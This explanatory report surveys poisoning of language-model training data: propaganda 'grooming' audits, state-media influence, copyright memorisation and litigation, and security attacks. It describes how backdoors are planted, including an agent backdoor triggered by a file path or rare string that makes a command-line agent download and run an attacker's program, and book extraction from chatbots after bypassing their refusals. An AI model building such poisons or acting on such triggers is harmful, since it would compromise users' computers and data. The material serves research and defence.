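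Few people seem to read the Pravda sites. One had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to The Decoder, a German news site about AI. The American Sunlight Project suggested in February 2025 that the real audience was chatbots, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". The large number of articles and small number of readers make this plausible, but they are only indirect evidence of intent, since a propaganda operation may also publish a lot to please whoever pays for it.

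A month later, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread and reported that they repeated the falsehoods in 33 percent of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) has a headline typical of the coverage, but it quotes a NewsGuard passage saying that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which is different from their training data. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, has since defined grooming as making low-quality text part of what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize".

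### The reply from academic researchers

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), a study in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, found a much lower rate. On April 22, 2025, its researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They worked from two cities, Manchester and Bern, and asked each question four times per chatbot in each city:

4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 repetitions × 13 questions = 416 answers

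Only 21 of the answers, or 5 percent, supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers, or 8 percent, cited a Pravda site, and nearly all of these came from Copilot. Four of the 34 used the site to support a falsehood. About a third of the other 30 presented the site as one side of conflicting reports, which may still give it more credit than it deserves.

The researchers blamed data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Almost all the citations appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories, such as detailed claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The chatbots had better pages to use for claims that major news outlets had widely debunked. The researchers also thought hallucination was unlikely, because several chatbots supported the same false claims and none invented web addresses.

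The academic study criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. If the last criticism is correct, NewsGuard's figure of 33 percent is too high. The two studies' figures also come from different chatbots, questions and dates, and the academic study's 416 answers are effectively a smaller sample because they come from the same 13 questions asked repeatedly. Gemini supported false claims in 13.5 percent of its answers, so the choice of chatbots alone makes a considerable difference.

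The low rate is better supported than the study's argument that data voids, rather than grooming, explain the citations. According to the study, successful grooming should produce Pravda citations for many kinds of question. But a network trying to influence chatbots would do best on obscure subjects, where it has the least competition, so successful grooming would also produce citations on those subjects. The study acknowledges that someone may create a data void on purpose. A lack of reliable sources and a deliberate effort to fill the gap can both contribute to the citations.

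Neither audit can show what the models learned in training, because both tested chatbots connected to search engines, and a citation of a Pravda site is evidence of retrieval. The Decoder reported that Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and then cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social network. This also suggests retrieval, since Microsoft could hardly have retrained the model that quickly to prefer one source over another, but could easily have changed which sites its search tool returned.

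### Later audits and the missing training data

NewsGuard's later audits have the same limitation. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) linked poor results that summer to chatbots having begun to search the web and declining fewer questions. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims from the news and found that the chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time. Not all of those claims came from the Pravda network, and chatbots are most likely to depend on retrieval when asked about recent news.

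Kamińska and Klynina (2026), in *Friend or Foe?*, asked four models about ten contested wartime narratives in Ukrainian, Russian and English. Anyone can download the models' parameters, and all four were fine-tuned from the same base model for different language communities. The model adapted for Ukrainian users was worst at resisting Russian disinformation when questioned in Russian, while the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most strongly. The comparison shows that a model's intended audience is a poor guide to its political answers, but not which training texts caused the differences.

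*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a report by the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab, found only 37 pages from the network's English-language site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Models available in March 2025 could therefore have learned very little from English Pravda pages in Common Crawl, so retrieval better explains NewsGuard's original result. But the companies' own crawlers might have collected more, and the models could have learned the same claims from the state media that Pravda copies.

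Even 40,000 pages is only about 0.002 percent of the roughly two billion in a single monthly crawl before filtering. Some developers remove such pages deliberately. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model for European languages whose training data excluded domains under EU sanctions, including those of the Pravda network. But the sites may also influence other sources. CheckFirst's *"Pravda" Network* counted more than 1,900 links to them in 44 language editions of Wikipedia, where a claim can remain in an article's text even if a corpus excludes the site it came from.

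### Evidence of learning in training

DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned Pravda articles, because the base model it used, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, had a training cutoff in December 2023. DFRLab tested older propaganda instead. When its researchers gave the model the opening sentence of a January 2023 article from RT, the Russian state broadcaster, the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. The article made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times.

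This is good evidence that the model trained on the text, although the text could have come from a site that copied RT. It is not evidence that the model would present the claims as true, since a model can recite a fairy tale without presenting it as fact. Failure to reproduce a text is weaker evidence that the model did not train on it. The model did not reproduce articles from another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from that campaign. DFRLab took this as a sign that a page can be archived without reaching the training data. But models memorise only some of their training text, so the articles could have been in the training data.

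Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, studied 2,183 search results in nine languages and found that a blocklist missed most of the documents supporting Russian propaganda, because many were on mainstream sites. Retrieval is therefore harder to fix than DFRLab suggests when it says a company can block the offending site. In the brand experiment, ordinary post-training removed most of the planted preference, which does not fit DFRLab's contrasting claim that only a full retraining can remove harmful content from a model's parameters.

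The strongest evidence that real propaganda can change a model through training comes from a study of Chinese state media. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 3.1 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus, closely matched text from state-coordinated media. That was 1.64 percent of the corpus's Chinese documents, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 percent.

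The group then pretrained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on additional state-coordinated text and compared its answers with those of the original. After only 6,400 documents, the new model gave the more pro-government answer nearly 80 percent of the time when asked in Chinese about Chinese politics, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the text had made no difference. The change came from the model's parameters, so this experiment separates the effects of training from those of retrieval, which the chatbot audits do not. But the model saw the documents all together at the end of its training, so the same number scattered through a full pretraining run might have much less effect.

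Commercial models show a similar pattern. Nine human judges compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's government in 75.3 percent of cases. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on newer models in 2026 and got broadly the same results. Training data could explain these differences, but so could differences between languages in the companies' post-training.

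Most of this text is probably not poison in the strict sense, because governments wrote it to persuade people. Waight and colleagues call its effect on models "institutional influence". Publishing such text would be poisoning if a government did it to influence models, and they warn that their findings give governments a reason to do so.

Propagandists have the most opportunity to influence training data in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media made up only 0.19 percent of English pages in FineWeb in 2025, but 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian pages in its multilingual counterpart. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of the English state media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Much of the recent rise occurred because independent public broadcasters blocked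 crawlers while most government-controlled outlets did not. Publishers who keep their work out of training data may therefore increase propagandists' share of that data.

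## Copyright infringement and poisoned data

Copyright lets authors decide who may copy their work, with some exceptions. Web corpora contain a lot of protected text, so developers face copyright claims even when nobody has poisoned anything. Suppose a crawler collects a page containing a chapter of a recent novel, and a developer trains a model on it. This raises three questions that people often run together:

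- Did the developer infringe copyright by copying the chapter for training?
- Does the trained model contain a copy of the chapter?
- If someone posted the chapter to get it into models, can that person make the developer liable?

The answer to the last question, the only one about poisoning, depends on the answers to the other two. Planted text can cause a developer legal trouble only if it is unlawful to copy the text for training, store it in a model or reproduce it in an answer.

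### Why models memorise repeated text

A model has memorised a passage if its parameters encode that particular text. Researchers usually test this by extraction, which means getting the model to write out the passage. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard test. A researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checks whether it writes the other 50 exactly.

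A model has to be very sure of every token to pass. Suppose it gives each correct token the probability p, given the correct tokens before it. Its chance of writing all 50 is then p^50:

| Probability of each token | Chance of writing all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

The tokens of a passage that appears once rarely reach high probabilities, because later training on other text partly undoes its effect. If the passage appears hundreds of times, training can raise the probabilities again before they have fallen back. A little more repetition can make a big difference, because raising the probability of each token from 95 to 99 percent makes exact reproduction about eight times as likely, as the table shows.

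Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, confirmed experimentally that repetition causes memorisation. They inserted invented sequences into books and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them from scratch. Because they controlled which sequences they inserted and how often, they could separate the effect of repetition from that of other features of the text. A model of this size does not normally memorise much, but it retained detectable traces of long sequences that were repeated many times.

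Removing duplicates from a corpus reduces memorisation but does not prevent it. A famous novel can appear on the web in several editions, in unauthorised copies and in thousands of quotations, and software that compares whole documents will miss many of these.

### Extracting books from commercial models

In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that the open 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had memorised some copyrighted books so thoroughly that they could extract them almost word for word with a short opening prompt. The researchers used a base model and controlled its settings, whereas commercial chatbots have had post-training and their developers add filters to stop them from reproducing copyrighted text.

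Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each one the opening words of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. These are the best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting only long passages that closely matched the book:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Had to bypass refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
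| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced nearly all of two protected books, while GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The team used different settings for each model, so the table is not a fair ranking. Near-complete recovery was also unusual. Most of the team's experiments on 11 protected books recovered 10 percent or less, even though it mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 was known to have memorised heavily. These models are no longer the newest, but the method still worked on some of the systems three months after the team had warned the companies.

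The experiment gives a good reason to say that a model can contain a copy of a book. A prompt with only the first sentence of a novel does not contain the rest, so the rest must come from the model's parameters. Nobody could find the novel by looking through the parameters, which are only numbers. But a compressed file is also unreadable until software turns it back into text, and few people would deny that it contains a copy.

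A better objection is that models reproduce most books only in fragments, if at all. The same model could therefore contain a copy of *Harry Potter* but not of a little-known novel from the same corpus.

### American rulings on training

American law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it was copied and the effect on the market for it. A use is more likely to be fair if it is transformative, which roughly means it gives the material a new purpose or meaning.

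In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled that training a language model on books can be fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge ruled that the training was fair use but that downloading and keeping pirated books was not. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence that the training harmed the market for their books, but warned that training without permission would often be illegal.

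Ahmed and colleagues point out that neither group of authors had good evidence that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Later plaintiffs may be able to produce such evidence, which could weaken a fair-use defence because a model that writes out a novel word for word has not transformed it.

Anthropic settled the claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and a court approved the settlement in July 2026. The settled claims concerned how Anthropic had acquired and kept the books, and the judge had already ruled that the training itself was fair use. A settlement is also not a court's decision on the law. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the settlement as a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material.

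On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit became the first American appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, and it decided against the developer, ROSS Intelligence. ROSS had built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. Its contractor prepared about 25,000 training memos, with many of their questions based on headnotes, the short summaries that editors at Westlaw, a legal database, write for each opinion. The court held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright and that ROSS's use of them was not fair use. The lower court had found that ROSS infringed 2,243 headnotes.

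ROSS used the headnotes only to train its software and never showed them to users. The case shows that a developer can infringe by copying text for training even if the finished system reproduces none of it. The court treated training as an intermediate step towards a competing product and called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

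The ruling's implications for chatbots are less clear. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that the system was not generative AI because it returned existing passages and created no new text. Madigan (2026), writing for a group representing rights holders in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, said that developers of generative AI should still be concerned. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS*, Authors Alliance (2026) objected to the decision. The ruling seems most dangerous for developers whose products directly replace the material they trained on. A general chatbot has many other uses, but it can also compete with particular publishers.

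### European rulings on whether a model holds a copy

European Union law lets people copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them by computer, unless the rights holder has opted out. This exception for text and data mining is narrower than a general fair-use rule, which the EU does not have.

On November 11, 2025, a Munich court considered how this exception applies to memorised song lyrics. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics in response to simple prompts. The court held that the lyrics memorised in the model and the lyrics in its answers were both reproductions (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*). It held that the exception covered OpenAI's copying to prepare the training data, but not the training itself. The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics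 and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI appealed *GEMA v. OpenAI* to the higher regional court in Munich.

A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a seemingly opposite result. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that during the trial Getty withdrew its main claim about training because it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. Getty still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains that the court rejected this argument because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures.

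The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The German court found that ChatGPT had memorised the lyrics, whereas Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its pictures. Getty argued instead that making the model in Britain would have been an infringement, as Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. A British court could still find that a model holds a copy if a claimant showed that the model could reproduce a protected work. Getty's appeal was due to be heard in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

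In the first case on generative AI before the EU's highest court, Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, is suing Google over its Gemini chatbot. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended that the court refuse to answer the questions about training. One reason was that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Szpunar still discussed training and concluded that it involves reproducing protected works.

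The Advocate General's advice on retrieval was more immediately useful to publishers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a chatbot that fetches news articles and reuses them in its answers can infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances. A developer whose model has memorised no articles could therefore still face a claim over what its chatbot retrieves.

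### Planting a protected picture

Someone could try to cause infringement on purpose. *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024) describes *SilentBadDiffusion*, an attack on image generators. The attacker aims to make a model reproduce a copyrighted picture without putting that picture in the training data.

Software first divides the copyrighted picture into its main visual elements and writes a short description of each. It then produces new images, each showing one element in a different setting, with a matching caption. A second program compares every new image with the original, and the attacker replaces any that look too similar. A developer who checks the training data for copies of the picture may therefore find none. After training, a prompt that combines the descriptions triggers the model to put the elements back together.

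Nobody appears to have shown the same thing for a protected passage of text. The closest test is a comparison in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025). The researchers split a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, into pairs of one token from each. They placed each pair among other random tokens in a separate training document. This only weakly taught their largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, to connect the prompt with the response. A model without this training would have done as well about once in 650 attempts, which is poor evidence of learning compared with the results of the other methods they tried.

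Text is probably harder to split up than a picture. An image generator can draw a familiar character's hat, face and coat in slightly different positions and still produce a recognisable copy, but a language model has to write a passage's words in nearly the right order to copy it.

An attacker could instead publish the whole passage on many websites. Deduplication would remove some of the copies, but this could still work for an obscure text, since Llama 3.1 reproduced a Russian state media article that Common Crawl had archived repeatedly. For a famous book, the new copies would add little to those already online.

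### Who would be liable for planted text

The person who plants someone else's work would usually infringe copyright just by posting it. The developer's position is harder to predict.

In the United States, a developer can infringe copyright without knowing that a text is protected or that someone planted it. A court can reduce the damages for an innocent infringer, in some cases to $200 a work. The developer copied the planted page for the same reason as any other text, so its fair-use argument for training would be much the same. A model's answer that reproduces the work would be harder to defend.

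A hidden trigger might help the developer in court. Courts may consider how easily a model reproduces protected text, and an output that only the attacker knows how to produce is unlikely to reduce the author's sales by much. The rights holder would have a stronger case if ordinary questions produced the text.

In the EU, planting copyrighted text could defeat the safeguards that developers rely on. A publisher may opt out of text mining on its own website, but a stranger who copies an article to another site can leave out the opt-out notice, so a crawler would not detect the publisher's objection. A developer could also have trouble showing that it had lawful access to an unauthorised copy. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, a memorised copy would infringe copyright whether or not the text had been planted.

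Rights holders might also plant their own work and sue developers who train on it. A developer could reply that the rights holder had consented to the copying, or had at least set a trap. Two American lawyers, Paul Hansmeier and John Steele, ran a similar scheme with pornographic films, which they put on file-sharing sites so they could threaten to sue people who downloaded them. Both pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit fraud, and in 2019 a court sentenced Hansmeier to 14 years in prison. The two lawyers had also deceived the courts about their role. A rights holder who openly publishes a book and later sues a developer has done nothing comparable.

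A stranger could therefore expose a developer to a copyright claim by planting protected text, but the method would be unreliable. The text has to reach the corpus, the model has to memorise it, and the rights holder has to discover this and sue. No court appears to have decided a case about text planted for this purpose.

### Nightshade

Rights holders can also alter their own work before a developer collects it. Nightshade, a free tool that University of Chicago researchers released in January 2024, alters pictures to discourage training without permission.

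The tool slightly changes the pixels of a picture, such as one of a dog. People still see a dog, but an image generator in training extracts features that resemble a cat's. Because the picture is still captioned "dog", the model learns to connect the word with the wrong features. In the researchers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil a model's response to a chosen word. This fits the fixed-count results for text.

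Nightshade is meant to make unlicensed pictures costly to use, so it meets the strict definition of poisoning. It does not prove that a particular developer used a particular picture. It has no close equivalent for text, because an artist can change thousands of pixels without anyone noticing, while a writer who changes words changes what people read.

### Copyright traps

A copyright trap is an invented passage that a rights holder adds to a work to detect copying. Mapmakers used to add fictitious streets for the same purpose. If a model assigns the passage a much higher probability than similar passages that were not in its training data, the model was probably trained on the work.

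Meeus and colleagues designed traps for models that do not memorise much on their own. In their experiment, the test for long, often-repeated traps had an AUC of 0.75. AUC is the chance that the test scores a randomly chosen trap from the training data higher than a similar passage from outside it. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect test 1, so this test ranked the pair wrongly about one time in four. That might justify further investigation, but a single trap like this would be weak evidence in court.

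Repeating a trap makes it easier to detect in the model, but also easier for a developer to remove as a duplicate. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly from one another. The paper argues that ordinary filters should keep these traps because they resemble human writing, but it leaves a full test to future work and notes that a developer looking for traps could remove them.

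### Winter Soldier

*Winter Soldier*, which Bouaziz and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, describes a less direct method. The method teaches a model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appears in the training data. Stopping the model from repeating its training text would therefore not block the response.

The owner of a dataset first chooses the secret prompt and response at random. Software then calculates how training on the secret would change a model's parameters, and searches for other text that would change them in nearly the same direction. If g_s is the direction for the secret and g_p the direction for the poisoned text, the software tries to maximise the cosine of the angle between them:

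cos(g_s, g_p)

A value of 1 means the directions are the same. The owner mixes the resulting texts into the dataset before publishing it. If a developer trains on the dataset, the many small changes add up, and the model learns the secret without having seen it. This is a harmless backdoor, since its only effect is a meaningless response to a prompt that nobody else would enter.

To test a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the secret response is among the model's ℓ most probable next tokens. If the vocabulary has V tokens, a model that never trained on the dataset includes a randomly chosen one with probability q = ℓ/V. Out of n secret tokens, the chance of exactly k matches is:

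C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. The models in the experiment had a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, so when ℓ is 20, q is about 0.04 percent. If the owner tests 20 secret tokens, three matches would happen by chance about once in 13 million tries.

For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, with four secrets and five-token responses, the chance of a false match was about 10^-55. By comparison, an existing test that checked the model for signs of 1,000 ordinary training samples gave a false-match probability of 2.5 percent. Poison made up less than 0.005 percent of the training tokens, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks.

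### How reliable the proof is

A positive result would be very good evidence that a model had trained on the dataset, if the owner chose the secret at random and kept it secret. The figure of 10^-55 depends on both conditions. In a real dispute, a court would have more reason to worry that the secret had leaked or that the owner had invented it after seeing the model's output. The owner could guard against the charge of invention by giving the secret to an independent person before publishing the dataset.

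A negative result proves little, because the poison can fail in several ways:

- **Filtering.** The poisoned texts are visibly garbled, and when Bouaziz and colleagues ran a standard quality classifier on them, it rated every one as low quality. A developer that discarded such text would remove all the evidence.
- **Post-training.** The team tested only pretrained models, so nobody knows whether the secret would survive this stage.
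- **Tokenizer.** The owner has to know how the developer's model divides text into tokens. The method worked between models of different sizes, but the team did not test it on models with different tokenizers.
- **Access.** The owner needs to see the model's most probable tokens, which a chatbot's ordinary interface does not show.

The method may also be hard to use on a modern corpus. One successful test, with a model of 360 million parameters, poisoned 0.003 percent of the training data, which is about 150,000 tokens out of 5 billion, or the length of a novel. For the main run of the smaller Olmo 3 model, the same rate would require 178 million tokens, more than almost any author could supply. If the number of poisoned tokens matters more than their share, as it seems to for simple backdoors, far fewer might be enough, but the team did not test this. The owner must also train a language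 model to create the poison, so the method suits a large publisher better than a single writer.

Even strong evidence of training settles only the factual question of whether a company used a work. It could have helped Like Company, whose questions about training faced problems partly because there was no evidence that Google had used its articles. It would have made little difference in the California cases, where the judges accepted that the companies had trained on the authors' books but ruled that the training was fair use.

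## Security failures caused by poisoned data

Poisoned training data can cause security failures as well as false beliefs. A false answer to a factual question does harm only if someone believes it, but errors in the program code, web links or computer commands that a model writes can take effect before anyone reviews them. Models also produce insecure output without being poisoned.

### Code, links and commands

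Code from a model runs with the permissions of the person who uses it. A weak encryption setting in that code may go unnoticed until an attacker reads the data it should have protected. Code that sends a password to the wrong address exposes the password the first time the program runs.

A wrong link can do similar damage. *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams*, by the security company Netcraft, describes a test that asked a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. Of the 97 domains the model suggested, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered or inactive, and five belonged to unrelated businesses. Anyone could have registered one of the unclaimed domains and put a false login page on it. The model did worse on small banks than on large ones, probably because its training data contains less about them. These errors look like hallucinations,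 which can produce dangerous links even when no one has poisoned the training data.

An AI agent is a model connected to software that carries out its instructions, such as opening a web page or deleting a file, without a person's involvement. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that coding agents already send requests to web addresses that their models generate, and that these addresses may be made up. An agent that can run commands could give an attacker control of the user's computer with a single line of text.

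### Poisoned code suggestions

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Roei Schuster and colleagues poisoned code completion models, which suggest how to continue a line of code as a programmer types. The poisoned models suggested insecure options with high confidence in places where security mattered. The group also designed attacks that affected only certain users, so everyone else would have seen normal suggestions.

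Ordinary security scanners could often detect the insecure code in these early attacks, according to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026). Later researchers therefore disguised it, for example by putting it in comments or rewriting it to look different but do the same thing. An attack called TrojanPuzzle left part of the insecure code out of the poisoned data and taught the model to copy the missing part from the user's file. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) points out that this will seldom work in practice, because the user's file has to contain the missing part.

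Most of these experiments poisoned fine-tuning data, and this method remains a concern for newer systems. Microsoft researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models could make coding agents run an attacker's code. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open model in an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). But she controlled the training herself, and a real attacker would still have to get other people to use the altered model.

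### The agent backdoor experiment

Hu and colleagues tested whether an outsider could plant a backdoor in an agent only by adding text to the pretraining data. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, with poison making up at most 0.1 percent of the tokens. They then used only clean data to train each model as a command-line agent, which answers a request by writing a command for the computer to run. The last stage of this post-training was reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

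The backdoor was supposed to make the agent write a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker could replace the program at any time, so the same command could serve many purposes.

The team tested two triggers. One was a rare string that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was a company's name in a file path, the text that tells a computer where to find a file. Such paths can occur naturally on that company's computers, so an employee could set off the backdoor by asking for help with a file. The path trigger worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned data.

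The attack's success depended heavily on the wording of the poisoned documents. Some imitated conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the command. Others resembled ordinary technical documents and stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact. With the path trigger, the technical documents produced a success rate of 92.7 percent in the largest model, compared with 3.2 percent for the imitated conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean example conversations easily overwrite a learned response but do not correct a false claim that the model can draw on later.

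These are the results for the fact-stating documents at a poison rate of 0.1 percent, after all the post-training:

| Model size | Path trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Path trigger, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

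The poison caused the behaviour, since models that the team trained without it never wrote the command, even when the trigger was present. The poisoned agents never wrote it in response to 300 ordinary command-line requests, and wrote it in at most 0.06 percent of tries when the team removed the rare string from the test tasks.

Clean post-training made the backdoor more effective. With the path trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model's 32-try success rate averaged 30.2 percent straight after pretraining and 92.0 percent after training on example answers, then barely changed. According to the team, the rate was lower at first because the base model had not yet learned the format of a conversation with a user. A developer who tested only the base model could seriously underestimate the danger.

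Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on five benchmarks of common sense and science, compared with 58.3 percent for the clean model.

### What the 92.7 percent means

The team gave the agent each of 995 requests 32 times and counted a success if any of the 32 answers contained the command. By this measure the attack succeeded on 92.7 percent of requests, compared with 50.9 percent in a single try. *新研究发现AI模型规模越大越易被预训练数据投毒，干净数据后训练难清除后门* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, correctly notes that 92.7 percent is neither the chance of failure in a single run nor the share of harmful programs that ran. The team did not execute the commands, but another AI model classified 98.5 percent of a sample of commands for the path trigger as ones that would have worked as written.

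Hu and colleagues defend the 32-try measure by pointing out that a deployed agent meets many users and an attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable, but it could suggest that repeated use makes every request dangerous. If each request had the same chance p of producing the command, the chance of at least one success in 32 tries would be:

1 − (1 − p)^32

With the rare string, 1.8 percent of attempts succeeded in the largest model. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, about 44 percent of requests would succeed at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5 percent did, so the successes came from a minority of requests.

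The results also varied between training runs. With the path trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models had success rates from 24.4 to 83.5 percent, although the three largest models all had rates between 87.9 and 96.7 percent. The average success rate rose with model size, but other poisoning experiments have produced conflicting results on whether larger models are more vulnerable.

Even the largest of these models is small and not very capable. On the 300 ordinary requests, the poisoned and clean agents each produced the exact reference command only about 12 percent of the time, though other commands may also have been correct. The attack also used one fixed command. Hu and colleagues did not show that poison could teach an agent to write a new, subtle security flaw into each program it works on, which would be harder to learn and probably harder for users to notice.

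### The amount of poison needed

The 0.1 percent poison rate amounted to 100 million tokens in roughly 500,000 documents. That is about 240 times the number of tokens that reliably made models produce nonsense in the 250-document experiment. When Hu and colleagues used only 250 documents, none of the agents they tested wrote the command. But these documents were much shorter than those in the earlier experiment, at about 200 tokens each, so the attack was weaker than one using 250 of the earlier documents.

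With 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005 percent of the corpus) and the rare string as the trigger, the largest agent's 32-try success rate was only 1.4 percent. Its single-try rate was 0.07 percent, or about 22 of 32,000 answers. The poison probably did have an effect, because the agent never wrote the command for the same tasks without the trigger. But another run with 20 times as much poison succeeded on only 0.8 percent of tasks, and the team attributes the difference to chance. The path trigger never worked in the two smaller agents with 2,500 poisoned documents, and the team did not test it in the largest model at that amount.

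The researchers also put the poison directly into the corpus. At the 0.13 percent inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, an attacker would have to comment on about 385 million pages to get 500,000 poisoned documents into a corpus, even if each comment could hold a whole document. Getting 2,500 in would take about 1.9 million pages. A determined attacker might manage that, but 2,500 documents had only a very weak effect in the experiment. The experiment is good evidence that post-training does not reliably remove this kind of backdoor, but much weaker evidence that an outsider could plant an effective one today.

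### Scam addresses in commercial models' code

In *Scam2Prompt*, Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025) looked for security failures that commercial models might already have learned from the web, without adding any poison themselves. They took the 28,570 pages that were still readable from two databases of known scam sites and had language models write programming requests based on each page's text. They then gave about 265,000 requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, without access to web search. On average, 4.24 percent of the resulting programs contained a web address that at least one of three security services classed as malicious.

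The figure of one dangerous program in 24 doesn't measure the risk in ordinary programming work, because the requests closely followed the subjects of scam pages. Some requests named the scam site, so a model could have copied the address from the request. All four models produced malicious addresses for 3,150 requests, and 1,991 of these named a known scam. Those 1,991 requests account for about 18 percent of all the malicious programs in the audit.

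Chen and colleagues turned 1,377 of the requests that had fooled all four models into a stress test, and gave it to seven models released in 2025. These are the results for four of them:

| Model | Malicious address, all requests | Refused by the content filter | Malicious address, completed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 40.2% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 1.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 8.4% | 37.8% |
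| DeepSeek V3.1 | 47.3% | 0.9% | 47.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it refused so many requests. Copying cannot explain these results, because three quarters of the requests named no scam site, and the models still failed on 13.8 to 48.8 percent of those. The group chose difficult requests, so the percentages are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often users encounter a scam. All seven models now have successors.

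### The $2,500 theft

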